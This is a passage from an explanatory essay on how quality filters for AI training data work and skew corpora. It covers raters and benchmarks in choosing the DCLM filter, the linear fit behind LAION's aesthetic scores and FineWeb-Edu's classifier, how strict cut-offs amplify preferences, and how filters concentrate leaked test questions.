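Li and colleagues compared raters directly by training the same classifier on four different sets of good examples. Each time, they kept the 10% of pages the classifier scored highest and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on them. In the table, CORE is an average over 22 tasks, and the last column is an average over all 53. Both are rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100. MMLU is plain accuracy, and guessing would score about 25.

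| Examples of quality | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0 | 19.1 |
| Reddit-linked pages alone | 34.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |

The explanations scored best on every measure, so they were used to train the DCLM filter. The judgment of people who had voted on answers thus replaced that of Wikipedia's editors and users who had voted on links. Li and colleagues also tried PageRank, which ranks sites by how many others link to them and so relies on site owners' judgment. In a test with smaller models, keeping the top fifth by PageRank gave a CORE score of 26.1, below the 27.5 for data without any such filter.

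However, Li and colleagues could use the benchmarks only to choose among the four sets they had thought to try, and someone had to rely on their own taste to propose instructions and simple explanations in the first place. The developers also decided which benchmark counted. A classifier that used word pairs did better than one that used only single words on CORE (41.0 against 40.0) and MMLU, but worse on the full set of 53 tasks (21.4 against 22.1). They chose the word pairs. Such gaps may be partly noise, and Li and colleagues concede that they could not properly study how much results vary between training runs.

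Benchmark authors are also a small group. MMLU, which influenced both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, is the work of seven researchers. Its questions cover academic and professional subjects, so a filter that favours textbook-like pages has an advantage. Benchmarks can also rule out a filter only on the basis of what they measure. If a filter favours one country's news or one dialect without affecting the scores, the benchmarks give no reason to reject it.

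Brown and colleagues did a weaker check of this kind on GPT-3's filter. They report that it lowered prediction error on a range of texts from outside the training data, but they set its strictness using the scores of WebText, one of the filter's examples of quality. The preferences of editors and upvoters probably had more influence on this filter than on those that developers chose by benchmark results.

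### When people judged the pages directly

Li and colleagues also tested whether human judgment picks out good training data. They asked 16 English-speaking AI graduate students and professors, all unpaid volunteers, to label 499 random pages as good or bad for training a language model. The pages had already passed the hand-written rules and deduplication. Three people labelled each page, and any two of them agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random labels. All three agreed on 281 pages, or 56%.

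The volunteers' instructions for judging a page's usefulness linked to a list of the benchmark tasks and encouraged them to look at it. The instructions also told them to consider whether the page would help with requests such as writing a poem or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. The worked examples marked a church's prayer-line schedule and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock as bad, and a recipe for five-spice noodles and a clumsy article on the pros and cons of buying a travel book as good.

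The researchers then measured how well each filter agreed with the majority verdicts, using the chance that the filter ranks a page people called good above one they called bad. Guessing would score 50%. They compared each filter's agreement with the CORE score of a model with about 1.4 billion parameters, trained on the pages that filter had chosen.

Filters that agreed more with the volunteers did not reliably produce better models. The best and worst fastText filters both agreed with the volunteers about 73% of the time. AskLLM, which uses a language model's yes-or-no answer to whether a page is suitable for training, agreed about 82% of the time. Yet the model trained on AskLLM's choices had a CORE score of about 28.5, while models trained with several of the fastText filters scored above 31. Models whose filters agreed more with the volunteers did slightly better on StrategyQA, which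 requires reasoning in several steps, and worse on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Both relationships were weak, and there was none on most other tests.

Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents. They suggest that people might choose too narrow a range of pages, but did not test this.

The experiment is weaker evidence against human raters than it sounds, because nobody trained a model on pages that people had chosen, or on pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from their labels. The evidence is a comparison of a limited number of filters, and AskLLM, the filter closest to the volunteers, had a prompt very like their instructions. Both covered useful knowledge, harmful content and help with writing letters, poems and emails. Some of the 82% may therefore reflect a shared rubric, and the poor result may be evidence against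 that rubric as much as against human judgment. Filtering with the quite different FineWeb-Edu rubric did raise benchmark scores.

The volunteers were also all AI researchers, and their instructions directed them to the tests that would decide the outcome. They were trying to predict what would help a model pass those tests, and on this evidence they weren't very good at it. Li and colleagues did not ask them what they would have liked a model to read.

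## How a few ratings become a score for everything

LAION had average ratings for about 430,000 pictures and wanted scores for 2.37 billion. For each rated picture, it scored more than 5,000 that nobody had judged. It did this with ordinary line-fitting, and the main text filters use closely related methods. The resulting scores lose some of what the raters thought and pick up other influences.

### Fitting the image score

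CLIP first turns each rated picture into an embedding of 768 numbers, which the software scales so that every embedding has length 1. The ratings for each picture become one average. The fit then looks for a list of weights, **w**, and a constant, *b*, that make this sum over all the rated pictures as small as possible:

Σ (**w**·**e** + *b* − *r̄*)²

Here **e** is a picture's embedding, *r̄* is its average rating, and **w**·**e** is the weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. After the fit, any picture on the web gets the score

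*s* = **w**·**e** + *b*

The predictor's code looks more complicated than this. In the copy published as IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, it has five layers containing about 928,000 adjustable numbers. But the code skips the functions that normally go between layers and let a network learn curves and exceptions. A chain of purely linear steps amounts to one linear step, so the whole predictor reduces to 768 weights and a constant. (During training the code also blanks out random values to discourage overfitting, so the result is close to a least-squares fit but not identical.)

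A formula like this applies the same rule to every image. If blur lowers the score of a portrait, it lowers the score of a night-time street scene by the same amount, unless CLIP's numbers for the two kinds of blur already differ.

As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose each picture has three numbers. The first runs from abstract (−1) to photographic (1), the second from objects to landscapes, and the third from dark to bright. Real CLIP numbers don't have such clear meanings. Two people, Ana and Ben, rate six pictures and disagree only about the abstract painting.

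| Picture | Embedding | Ana | Ben | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph | (1, 0, 0) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Abstract painting | (−1, 0, 0) | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Landscape | (0, 1, 0) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Kettle | (0, −1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Bright room | (0, 0, 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Dark room | (0, 0, −1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With embeddings this simple, *b* is the mean of the six averages, 5.5. Each weight is half the difference between the two pictures at the ends of its scale: (7 − 5)/2 = 1, (8 − 4)/2 = 2 and (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5. The filter is therefore

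*s* = *e*<sub>1</sub> + 2*e*<sub>2</sub> + 1.5*e*<sub>3</sub> + 5.5

None of the fitted scores matches its average exactly, because three weights and a constant can't fit all six averages. The filter can now score pictures that neither Ana nor Ben has seen. A photographic landscape at (0.6, 0.8, 0) gets 0.6 + 1.6 + 5.5 = 7.7, and a dark abstract painting at (−0.6, 0, −0.8) gets −0.6 − 1.2 + 5.5 = 3.7.

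### What averaging loses

If the filter had learned from Ana's ratings alone, the first weight would have been −1 and the dark abstract painting would have scored 5.6. With Ben's ratings alone, the weight would have been 3 and the score 1.8. The actual score of 3.7 is halfway between the two and matches neither person's taste. When everyone rates the same pictures, fitting the average ratings by least squares always gives the average of the filters that each person's ratings would have produced alone.

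Training on the separate votes would not help. For a picture with *n* votes *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub>, the average squared error of a score *s* is

(1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *r*<sub>j</sub>)² = (*s* − *r̄*)² + the variance of the votes

The variance does not depend on *s*, so it doesn't affect the weights. If LAION had used all of AVA's nearly 54 million votes, with each photograph counting equally, the fit would have been the same. To preserve the disagreement among voters, a filter would have to predict the spread of votes as well as the average.

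Murray and colleagues looked through examples and found that unconventional photographs divided AVA's voters most, so this loss affects those pictures more than others. They also found that 11 of the 20 contests whose votes varied least had no set theme. They suggest that voters in themed contests disagreed about how well an entry fitted the theme, as well as about its beauty.

An average can also suit some people much better than others. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of images from an existing rated collection, then checked how well the images' scores predicted the choices. The scores represented some people's preferences significantly better than others'. Predictions tailored to each person from a few examples had the same problem. It was hard to tell in advance whom the scores would suit.

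### Ratings on different scales

The predictor is fitted as if every average rating measured the same thing. Taylor and colleagues criticise this because only AVA's scores are relative to a contest theme.

Pooling the three collections can turn a difference in rating habits into a visual preference. Suppose Discord users simply gave higher ratings than photographers do. Because the formula has only one constant for all three collections, the fit could account for this only by raising the weights on whatever distinguishes generated images from photographs. Pictures across the web that look like the generated images would then score higher.

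The low averages in AVA contests with gloomy themes can have a similar effect. Subtracting each contest's average before fitting would remove the effect of the theme, but it would also remove real differences in skill between contests. Two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to members who had already won awards.

### What the embedding adds and leaves out

Two pictures with the same embedding get the same score, even if the raters disagreed about them, so the choice of embedding affects how closely the scores can match the ratings. *CLIP knows image aesthetics* (Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho, 2022) fitted the same kind of linear model to AVA's average ratings twice, once using CLIP embeddings and once using embeddings from a model trained to name what is in a picture. On 25,551 held-out photographs, the rank correlation with the voters' averages was 0.68 for CLIP and 0.57 for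 the other model.

The votes and the formula were the same, so the difference came from the embeddings. Hentschel and colleagues reason that a model trained to recognise a dog in any light learns to ignore the light, whereas CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, which might describe lighting, composition or mood. They used a smaller version of CLIP than LAION did, so the figures for LAION's predictor may differ. Their version also shrank each picture and cropped it to 224 by 224 pixels, which can remove fine detail and spoil the composition.

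In another test, Hentschel and colleagues ranked AVA's pictures without fitting anything to the photographers' votes. They compared each picture's embedding with those of flattering and unflattering phrases, using words such as "outstanding" and "horrible". This ranking had a correlation of 0.44 with the voters' ranking, and 0.54 when the phrases also took account of the picture's content. CLIP had thus already learned something about which pictures people praise from the captions they write on the web, and LAION's predictor builds on that.

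### Fitting the text scores

The DCLM filter uses fastText, which gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a list of numbers, averages the lists over a page and applies one more set of weights. This is equivalent to giving each word or pair a single weight and computing

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*ū* + *c*)))

where *ū* is the average weight over the page and *c* is a constant. The formula keeps the score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the examples of quality score close to 1 and the ordinary web pages close to 0. Apart from the pairs, word order makes no difference, so a page with its sentences shuffled would score almost the same as the original.

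Li and colleagues knew that a classifier might rely on any difference between the examples of quality and the ordinary pages. When they tested Wikipedia as the example of quality, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles. They also thought it might have helped that a tool had removed menus and other repeated text from the ordinary pages.

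FineWeb-Edu's classifier uses the same formula as the image predictor, with Llama's score for a page in place of the average rating. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and rounded the results to whole numbers. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. Because a simple linear model was fitted to so many labels, Llama's random errors should mostly cancel out, but its consistent biases remain because fitting the model can't separate them from educational value.

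The embedding model also accepts at most 512 tokens, and Hugging Face's sample code truncates longer text. A long page's score therefore depends only on its first few hundred words.

On the 46,867 test pages, the classifier's rounded score matched Llama's on 71% and was within one point on 99%. It did less well at separating pages to keep from pages to drop:

| | Classifier: 3 or more | Classifier: below 3 |
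|---|---|---|
| Llama: 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 |
| Llama: below 3 | 834 | 41,694 |

The classifier rejected 38% of the pages that Llama would have kept, and Llama would have rejected 24% of the pages that the classifier kept. Hugging Face reports an F1 score of 82%, a measure that combines these two kinds of error, but the score for kept pages alone is 68%. The published figure seems to be an average of that and the 97% for rejected pages, which are far more common and easier to get right. Over nine in ten of the errors were close calls, involving pages that Llama had scored 2 or 3.

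Very high scores almost disappeared. Llama gave 125 of these pages a 5, while the classifier gave a 5 to only three, one of which was among the 125. Least squares tends to bunch fitted scores together because, when an embedding only partly predicts a score, the guess with the smallest expected error is closer to the average.

Some developers add another round of copying. For *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model, they had a large language model score about 6,000 documents, then trained a smaller model that gave the same score 70.7% of the time. The smaller model was too slow to run on the whole corpus, so they trained a fastText classifier on about 480,000 of its decisions to keep or discard a document. The classifier was about 90 times faster and matched the smaller model's decisions on 94.4% of new documents. That figure measures only how well the classifier copied the smaller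 model, including its errors, although the developers describe the result as "no loss of accuracy".

### Stand-ins for quality

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the DCLM score as a measure of how closely a page resembles the examples of quality, which is a natural but slightly inaccurate reading of how the classifier works.

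*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains why. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of page would give page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*))

where the two *p*'s are how likely such a page is in the reference corpus and on the ordinary web. The ranking depends on the ratio between them. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the reference corpus and 1% of the web, while riddles make up 1% and 0.1%. A recipe then scores 0.80 and a riddle 0.91, although the reference corpus has four times as many recipes. Being rare on the web raises a page's score.

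Text scores lower when it resembles ordinary web pages, which can hurt good writing. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, rebuilt a DCLM-style classifier and looked at the texts with the most extreme scores. It gave many well-formed texts, particularly ones resembling news articles, a 0% probability of being high quality. One was a list of companies' donations to Covid relief. Many texts with a 100% probability were noise or nonsense. They partly attribute these errors to the ordinary pages used as bad examples, which included plenty of good writing. They were proposing a rival method and examined only extreme scores from their own rebuilt classifier, so their examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

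*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper from Apple and Oxford, also tested whether filtering finds text like the reference corpus. The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of web pages. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But for most reference corpora, it made the models better at predicting the reference text only up to a point, and then made them worse. For two of the corpora, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference text less well than models trained on unfiltered pages.

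The researchers divided one reference corpus into tenths by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, models trained on the filtered data got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest. The filter favoured the part of the reference corpus that looked least like the ordinary web. The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and it uses prediction error as an indirect measure of how similar two collections are.

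They also found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers, used length as a cue. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than those in the web sample they used, and the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when they also selected ordinary pages of similar length. A classifier trained on another reference corpus, KnowledgePile, did not have the problem, so whether a classifier uses length depends on its training examples. Other cues may be harder to detect than length, which is easy to measure.

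Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) faced the same uncertainty across languages in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages much like one trained on French, with a rank correlation of 0.88. It may have learned something general about good writing, or it may have learned a format that the high-quality examples shared in every language, such as Wikipedia markup or instruction templates. The researchers say they cannot tell which.

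### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how style affects classifier scores by changing the style of web pages while trying to keep the content fixed. They took 100,000 random FineWeb pages and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

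Rewriting the pages raised the mean FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49. The mean scores from NVIDIA's classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. At the usual cut-off of 3, rewriting changed FineWeb-Edu's result from reject to accept in about 6 or 7% of cases (the paper gives both figures). That is a large share for a classifier that kept only 7.5% of Hugging Face's test pages. In a separate test, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas.

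One of the pages was a customer's account of brewing tea with chocolate chips in it. The original scored 0.52 and the rewritten version, which was no more instructive, scored 2.76. Since FineWeb-Edu rounds its scores, that counts as a 3, and the tea review would have entered the corpus. An invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. (A straight line has no floor, so scores can fall below zero.)

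Some of the increase may be legitimate, because disorganised pages lose points under the rubric. The experiment also had no comparison style, so the classifiers may have responded to headings, tidier sentences or the way language models write, rather than to anything specific to Wikipedia. An automatic rewrite of 100,000 pages is also bound to have changed some facts.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested whether the fault lay with the classifier or with the model that labelled its training pages. They asked master's students to score 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu rubric, with three students per page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, which is slightly newer than the labelling model. This suggests that Llama scores pages generously and that the classifier learned to do the same.

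The 100 pages were far from typical, however. The researchers started with the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then chose from these so that each Llama score was equally common. This made the average Llama score about 2.5, compared with 1.3 on Hugging Face's test pages. Pages picked for high scores tend to include some that Llama overrated by chance, so a second rater would probably give lower scores overall even if Llama didn't generally score pages higher than the students did. The 0.77 is therefore a poor estimate of how much higher Llama would score ordinary web pages than the students would.

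A filter's score combines the preferences of the raters or rubric writers, the judge's own tendencies, and artefacts of the fit, such as higher scores for short pages or encyclopedic prose. If a filter favours some kind of picture or page, the score alone can't show whether its raters would have wanted that.

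## How a cut-off amplifies a preference

A filter's scores affect the corpus only when developers use them to decide what to keep. A cut-off can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in the corpus, and a stricter cut-off usually makes that difference larger.

### Lift and pointwise mutual information

Lift measures how much a filter changes the share of some feature, such as being a recipe:

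lift = P(feature | kept) / P(feature)

If recipes make up 2% of the pages before filtering and 3% afterwards, their lift is 1.5. A lift of 1 means no change. Bayes' rule gives the same number in another form:

lift = P(kept | feature) / P(kept)

The filter's lift for recipes is 1.5, meaning it keeps them one and a half times as often as it keeps pages in general. A filter that keeps 10% of its pool cannot give any kind of page a lift above 10, because it can at most keep every page of that kind.

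Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the lift. It is 0 when the filter leaves a feature's share of the data unchanged, positive when the share rises and negative when it falls. With natural logarithms, doubling the share gives a PMI of 0.69 and halving it gives −0.69.

Both measures are relative, so they don't show how many items are involved. Taylor and colleagues used PMI to compare the captions of LAION images that scored at least 6.5 with those of all images that scored at least 4.5. Two of their search terms had the same PMI of −0.95, but one matched 9,617 of the high-scoring images and the other matched 26. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise reading PMI alongside the raw counts.

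### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

Suppose a pool contains two equally large groups of pages. Both have bell-shaped (normal) score distributions with the same spread, but one group averages half a standard deviation lower. Their scores overlap so much that a random page from the lower group outscores one from the higher group 36% of the time. The table shows the effect of four cut-offs.

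| Higher group kept | Lower group kept | Ratio | Lower group's share of kept data | Its lift | Its PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 1.1 | 47% | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 38% | 0.76 | −0.27 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 27% | 0.54 | −0.61 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 19% | 0.38 | −0.96 |

Every row uses the same scores. A developer who removes only the worst pages barely changes the balance between the groups, while one who keeps only the best 1% of the higher group cuts the lower group's share of the data from half to less than a fifth.

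The ratio grows because of the shape of the bell curve. At a score *t* standard deviations above the higher group's average, pages from the higher group outnumber those from the lower group by

exp(*t*/2 + 1/8)

which is 1.1 at the higher group's average and 3.6 at the strictest cut-off in the table. It keeps rising as *t* does.

The result depends on the two groups' scores having the same spread. If the lower group's scores were one and a half times as spread out, a cut-off that keeps half of the higher group's pages would keep 37% of the lower group's, but a cut-off that keeps 1% of the higher group's would keep 3% of the lower group's. The lower group would then be over-represented under the stricter cut-off. Comparing only average scores in an audit can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about even the direction of the effect.

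### LAION's cut-offs

Schuhmann published six overlapping subsets of LAION's 2.37 billion images with English captions, each with a different minimum score. The shares that passed roughly fit a bell curve with an average score of 4.5 and a standard deviation a little under 0.6, so half a standard deviation is about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. The last column of the table shows how much more often, under this approximation, images in general would pass than a kind of image that averages 0.3 points lower.

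| Minimum score | Images | Share of all images | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 1.6 |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 2.1 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | 4.7 |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% | 5.9 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | 7.2 |

Raising the minimum score from 5 to 6.5 cuts the share of images kept from one in four to one in 3,800. A preference that roughly halves a kind of image's chances of being kept at 5 would cut them to about a seventh at 6.5. The half and the seventh are illustrative rather than measured, and such estimates are least reliable at high scores, where a small departure from the bell curve matters most.

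According to Taylor and colleagues, computer vision researchers often use the 6.5 subset to fine-tune image generators (train them further on a smaller collection). Raising the minimum score as training progresses also makes the amplification strongest in the last stages.

### Selecting for more than taste

So far the calculation treats the score as if it were the preference itself. A real filter imitates its raters imperfectly, and a strict cut-off also selects for its mistakes. If all quantities are in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between the score and the raters' taste, the score splits into two unrelated parts:

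score = *r* × taste + √(1 − *r*²) × everything else

Let *i* be the number of standard deviations by which the kept items' average score exceeds the pool's average. If scores are normally distributed, *i* is 0.80 when the filter keeps the top half, 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%. The kept items average *r* × *i* standard deviations above the pool in taste, and √(1 − *r*²) × *i* above it in everything else.

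Scores from Hentschel and colleagues' CLIP-based model had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the AVA voters' average ratings. If *r* is taken to be 0.68, the top 1% of pictures by score would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in the voters' taste and 1.95 above it in whatever else raised the score. The shift in taste is larger than the other shift only if *r* is above 0.71.

Some of "everything else" is harmless random error. The rest is consistent artefacts, such as the higher scores that a classifier trained on OpenOrca gave to short pages. Since *i* multiplies both the taste and the artefacts, a stricter cut-off strengthens them in the same proportion. It therefore can't correct a filter that has learned the wrong cue.

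### Filters in sequence

Most pages go through several filters. Suppose a set of rules keeps 80% of one group's pages and 60% of another's, a ratio of 1.33, and a classifier keeps 50% and 25%, a ratio of 2. If passing the rules doesn't change a page's chance of passing the classifier within either group, the two filters together keep 40% and 15%, a ratio of 2.67, which is the product of the two separate ratios.

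If the filters reject the same pages, the product overstates the effect. In the extreme case where every page that passes the classifier also passes the rules, the pipeline keeps 50% and 25%, and the ratio stays at 2. If the filters tend to reject different pages, the ratio can be larger than the product.

Real filters often remove the same pages. Mohri and colleagues applied three common rules to the same sample of Common Crawl. A language detector for English kept 28.2% of the tokens, a check for excessive repetition kept 45.3%, and a requirement for common English words such as "the" and "with" kept 50.4%. If the three rules were independent, only 6.4% of the tokens would survive all of them. But 13% survived these rules and several others, probably in part because the language detector and the common-word requirement both remove pages in other languages. After deduplication and the DCLM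 classifier, 2.1% of the original tokens remained.

Learned filters overlap less than their shared aim might suggest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares the top 10% of pages chosen by the DCLM classifier and by two filters that select pages resembling benchmark questions. Of the pages each filter chose, 19% were chosen by all three, compared with about 1% expected if the filters were independent. A developer who kept only pages that passed all three would keep about 2% of the pool, and would be selecting for whatever the filters have in common.

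The lifts of successive filters always multiply, and their PMIs add, if an audit measures each filter on the data that reached it. Taylor and colleagues' figures cover only the step from a cut-off of 4.5 to one of 6.5, so the full effect on LAION's images would also include the PMI of the first cut at 4.5.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of a web corpus, then used those pages as the examples of quality for a second classifier and kept that classifier's top 1%. A model trained on this 1% answered 53.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. The second selection was also much stricter, so the gain may not come from filtering twice. Filtering can also compound across generations of models, when a model trained on filtered data helps to filter data for its successors.

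### What FineWeb-Edu and DCLM do to the mix

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) measured lift for the two best-known open text filters. The corpus was 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, already filtered by rules and deduplicated. A large language model, Llama-3.1-405B, sorted a sample of pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. Small classifiers trained on its labels then labeled the whole corpus. When the large model was at least 75% confident, the classifiers agreed with it on 93.5% of topics and 91.8% of formats.

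For each filter, the researchers then kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens, about 15% of the corpus. The table shows the share of tokens for selected topics and then selected formats, with the lift in brackets.

| | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% (3.8) | 8.4% (2.0) |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% (4.0) | 3.2% (1.4) |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% (2.2) | 7.6% (1.2) |
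| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% (1.1) | 12.4% (1.6) |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% (0.2) | 8.8% (1.1) |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% (0.2) | 4.7% (1.5) |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% (0.2) | 3.8% (0.5) |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% (0.5) | 2.4% (0.4) |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% (4.2) | 6.9% (1.9) |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% (3.6) | 4.9% (1.8) |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% (1.5) | 2.6% (3.2) |
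| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% (0.5) | 12.4% (1.5) |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% (0.7) | 5.4% (2.9) |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% (0.7) | 3.9% (0.4) |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% (0.4) | 2.8% (0.2) |

Since each filter kept 15% of the tokens, a lift of 4.0 means FineWeb-Edu kept about 60% of the text on history, while a lift of 0.2 means it kept about 3% of the text on entertainment. The people who wrote its rubric asked for material relevant to school curricula. They did not ask for fewer pages about sport, but the budget was fixed, so keeping more curricular material meant keeping less of other text.

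The DCLM filter triples the share of question-and-answer forums, which also fits its training on questions and answers. Its high lift for creative writing is more surprising, though people do ask chatbots for stories and poems.

A filter can change the mix of kinds of text, and it can also select particular pages within each kind. To separate these effects, Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each combination of topic and format. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting datasets and averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks.

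| Training data | Average score | Share of the filter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered corpus | 51.6% | |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 100% |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages | 53.8% | 84% |
| DCLM | 55.1% | 100% |
| DCLM's mix, random pages | 52.8% | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage on these tests came from favoring certain topics and formats. Copying only its mix of topics kept 29% of the gain, and copying only its mix of formats kept 33%. DCLM's advantage depended more on which pages it selected within each topic and format. The exact percentages are uncertain because the gains are only a few points, so ordinary variation between training runs could shift them.

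The FineWeb-Edu classifier's choice of pages within each topic and format had a large effect on the model, even if it added little to the benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on ordinary pages held back from the corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 for the model trained on unfiltered data, 12.9 for the one trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu itself. The classifier moved the training data much further from the ordinary web than its preference for certain topics and formats would have done alone.

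### A separate cut-off for each kind of page

With a single cut-off, a good page about gardening has to reach the same score as a good page about physics. Wettig and colleagues also tried setting a quota for each combination of topic and format and filling it with the highest-scoring pages of that kind, which amounts to a separate threshold for each combination. The mix then depends on the quotas instead of the filter, though somebody still has to choose them.

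The researchers chose their data mix using two benchmarks: MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests predicting how everyday situations continue. They trained 512 very small models on random mixes and fitted a statistical model to predict which mix would do best on each benchmark. The mix for MMLU gave science and technology 26% of the tokens, while the mix for HellaSwag gave it 2% and gave home and hobbies 17%. The researchers used a compromise between the two mixes.

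With these quotas, FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, and DCLM's from 55.1% to 56.1%. FineWeb-Edu had scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, below the 57.5% for unfiltered data. The quotas raised that score to 62.5% and barely changed its MMLU score. The researchers had tuned the quotas to these two tests, so the other seven are a fairer check, and FineWeb-Edu's average on those rose by about 1.6 points.

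The quotas alone, filled with random pages, scored 54.6%, slightly more than FineWeb-Edu with a single cut-off. So a developer could get much the same benchmark benefit by openly choosing subjects and formats, and other people could read and dispute those choices more easily than a classifier's weights.

*Olmo 3* reports that its method of repeating better pages more often consistently beat a flat cut-off. Lift can be calculated for this method by replacing the chance of keeping a page with the average number of times a model sees it. In the two-group example, if the model sees pages above the 50% cut-off once and those above the 10% cut-off twice, the higher group gets 1.7 times as much exposure as the lower one, compared with 1.6 for the 50% cut-off alone. Repeating the best pages strengthens the preference, but much less than keeping only those pages.

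### Leaked test questions

A filter can also amplify content that nobody wanted it to select. In *Gaperon*, a report on a set of French and English language models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) tested how filters treat benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. They hid 35 questions, with their answers, among 99,965 FineWeb pages. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and ten from GPQA (very difficult science questions). They then had four classifiers rank all 100,000 documents.

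The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, all of those questions would remain in a corpus a twentieth of the size, making them about 20 times as common, the largest increase a 5% cut-off allows. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, though less consistently. The researchers' own classifier, trained on general criteria such as accuracy and clarity, did not rank them noticeably higher than other text.

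The filters probably score solved exam questions highly because they resemble the text the filters were trained to favor, which was direct answers for DCLM and teaching material for FineWeb-Edu. But the test used only 35 tidy documents, and a leaked question on a real page may appear alongside advertisements and comments that lower its score. If leaked questions are very rare to begin with, they may also still be rare after a twentyfold increase.

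Godey and colleagues found some sign of the effect in practice. They estimated that 1% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in the training data of the first OLMo model and 24% in that of OLMo 2, which used the DCLM classifier. But the two datasets differ in other ways too, and the search also counted stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest, but so did one of the researchers' own models, trained on a different data mix. The matched questions may therefore be easier.

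Developers choose filters by benchmark scores, so a filter that concentrates leaked test questions could win just because its model trained on them. Leakage doesn't seem to explain most of the gains, at least for one filter that looks for pages resembling benchmark questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that removing text that overlapped with the tests lowered the model's average score only from 62.5% to 62.3%.

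### Over-filtering

Researchers knew that a cut-off could be too strict before most of these filters existed. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, imitated GPT-3's filter with a classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its examples of quality. The classifier discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents across six levels of strictness. To keep the amount of data constant, Gao made a 40-gigabyte training set at each level, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set.

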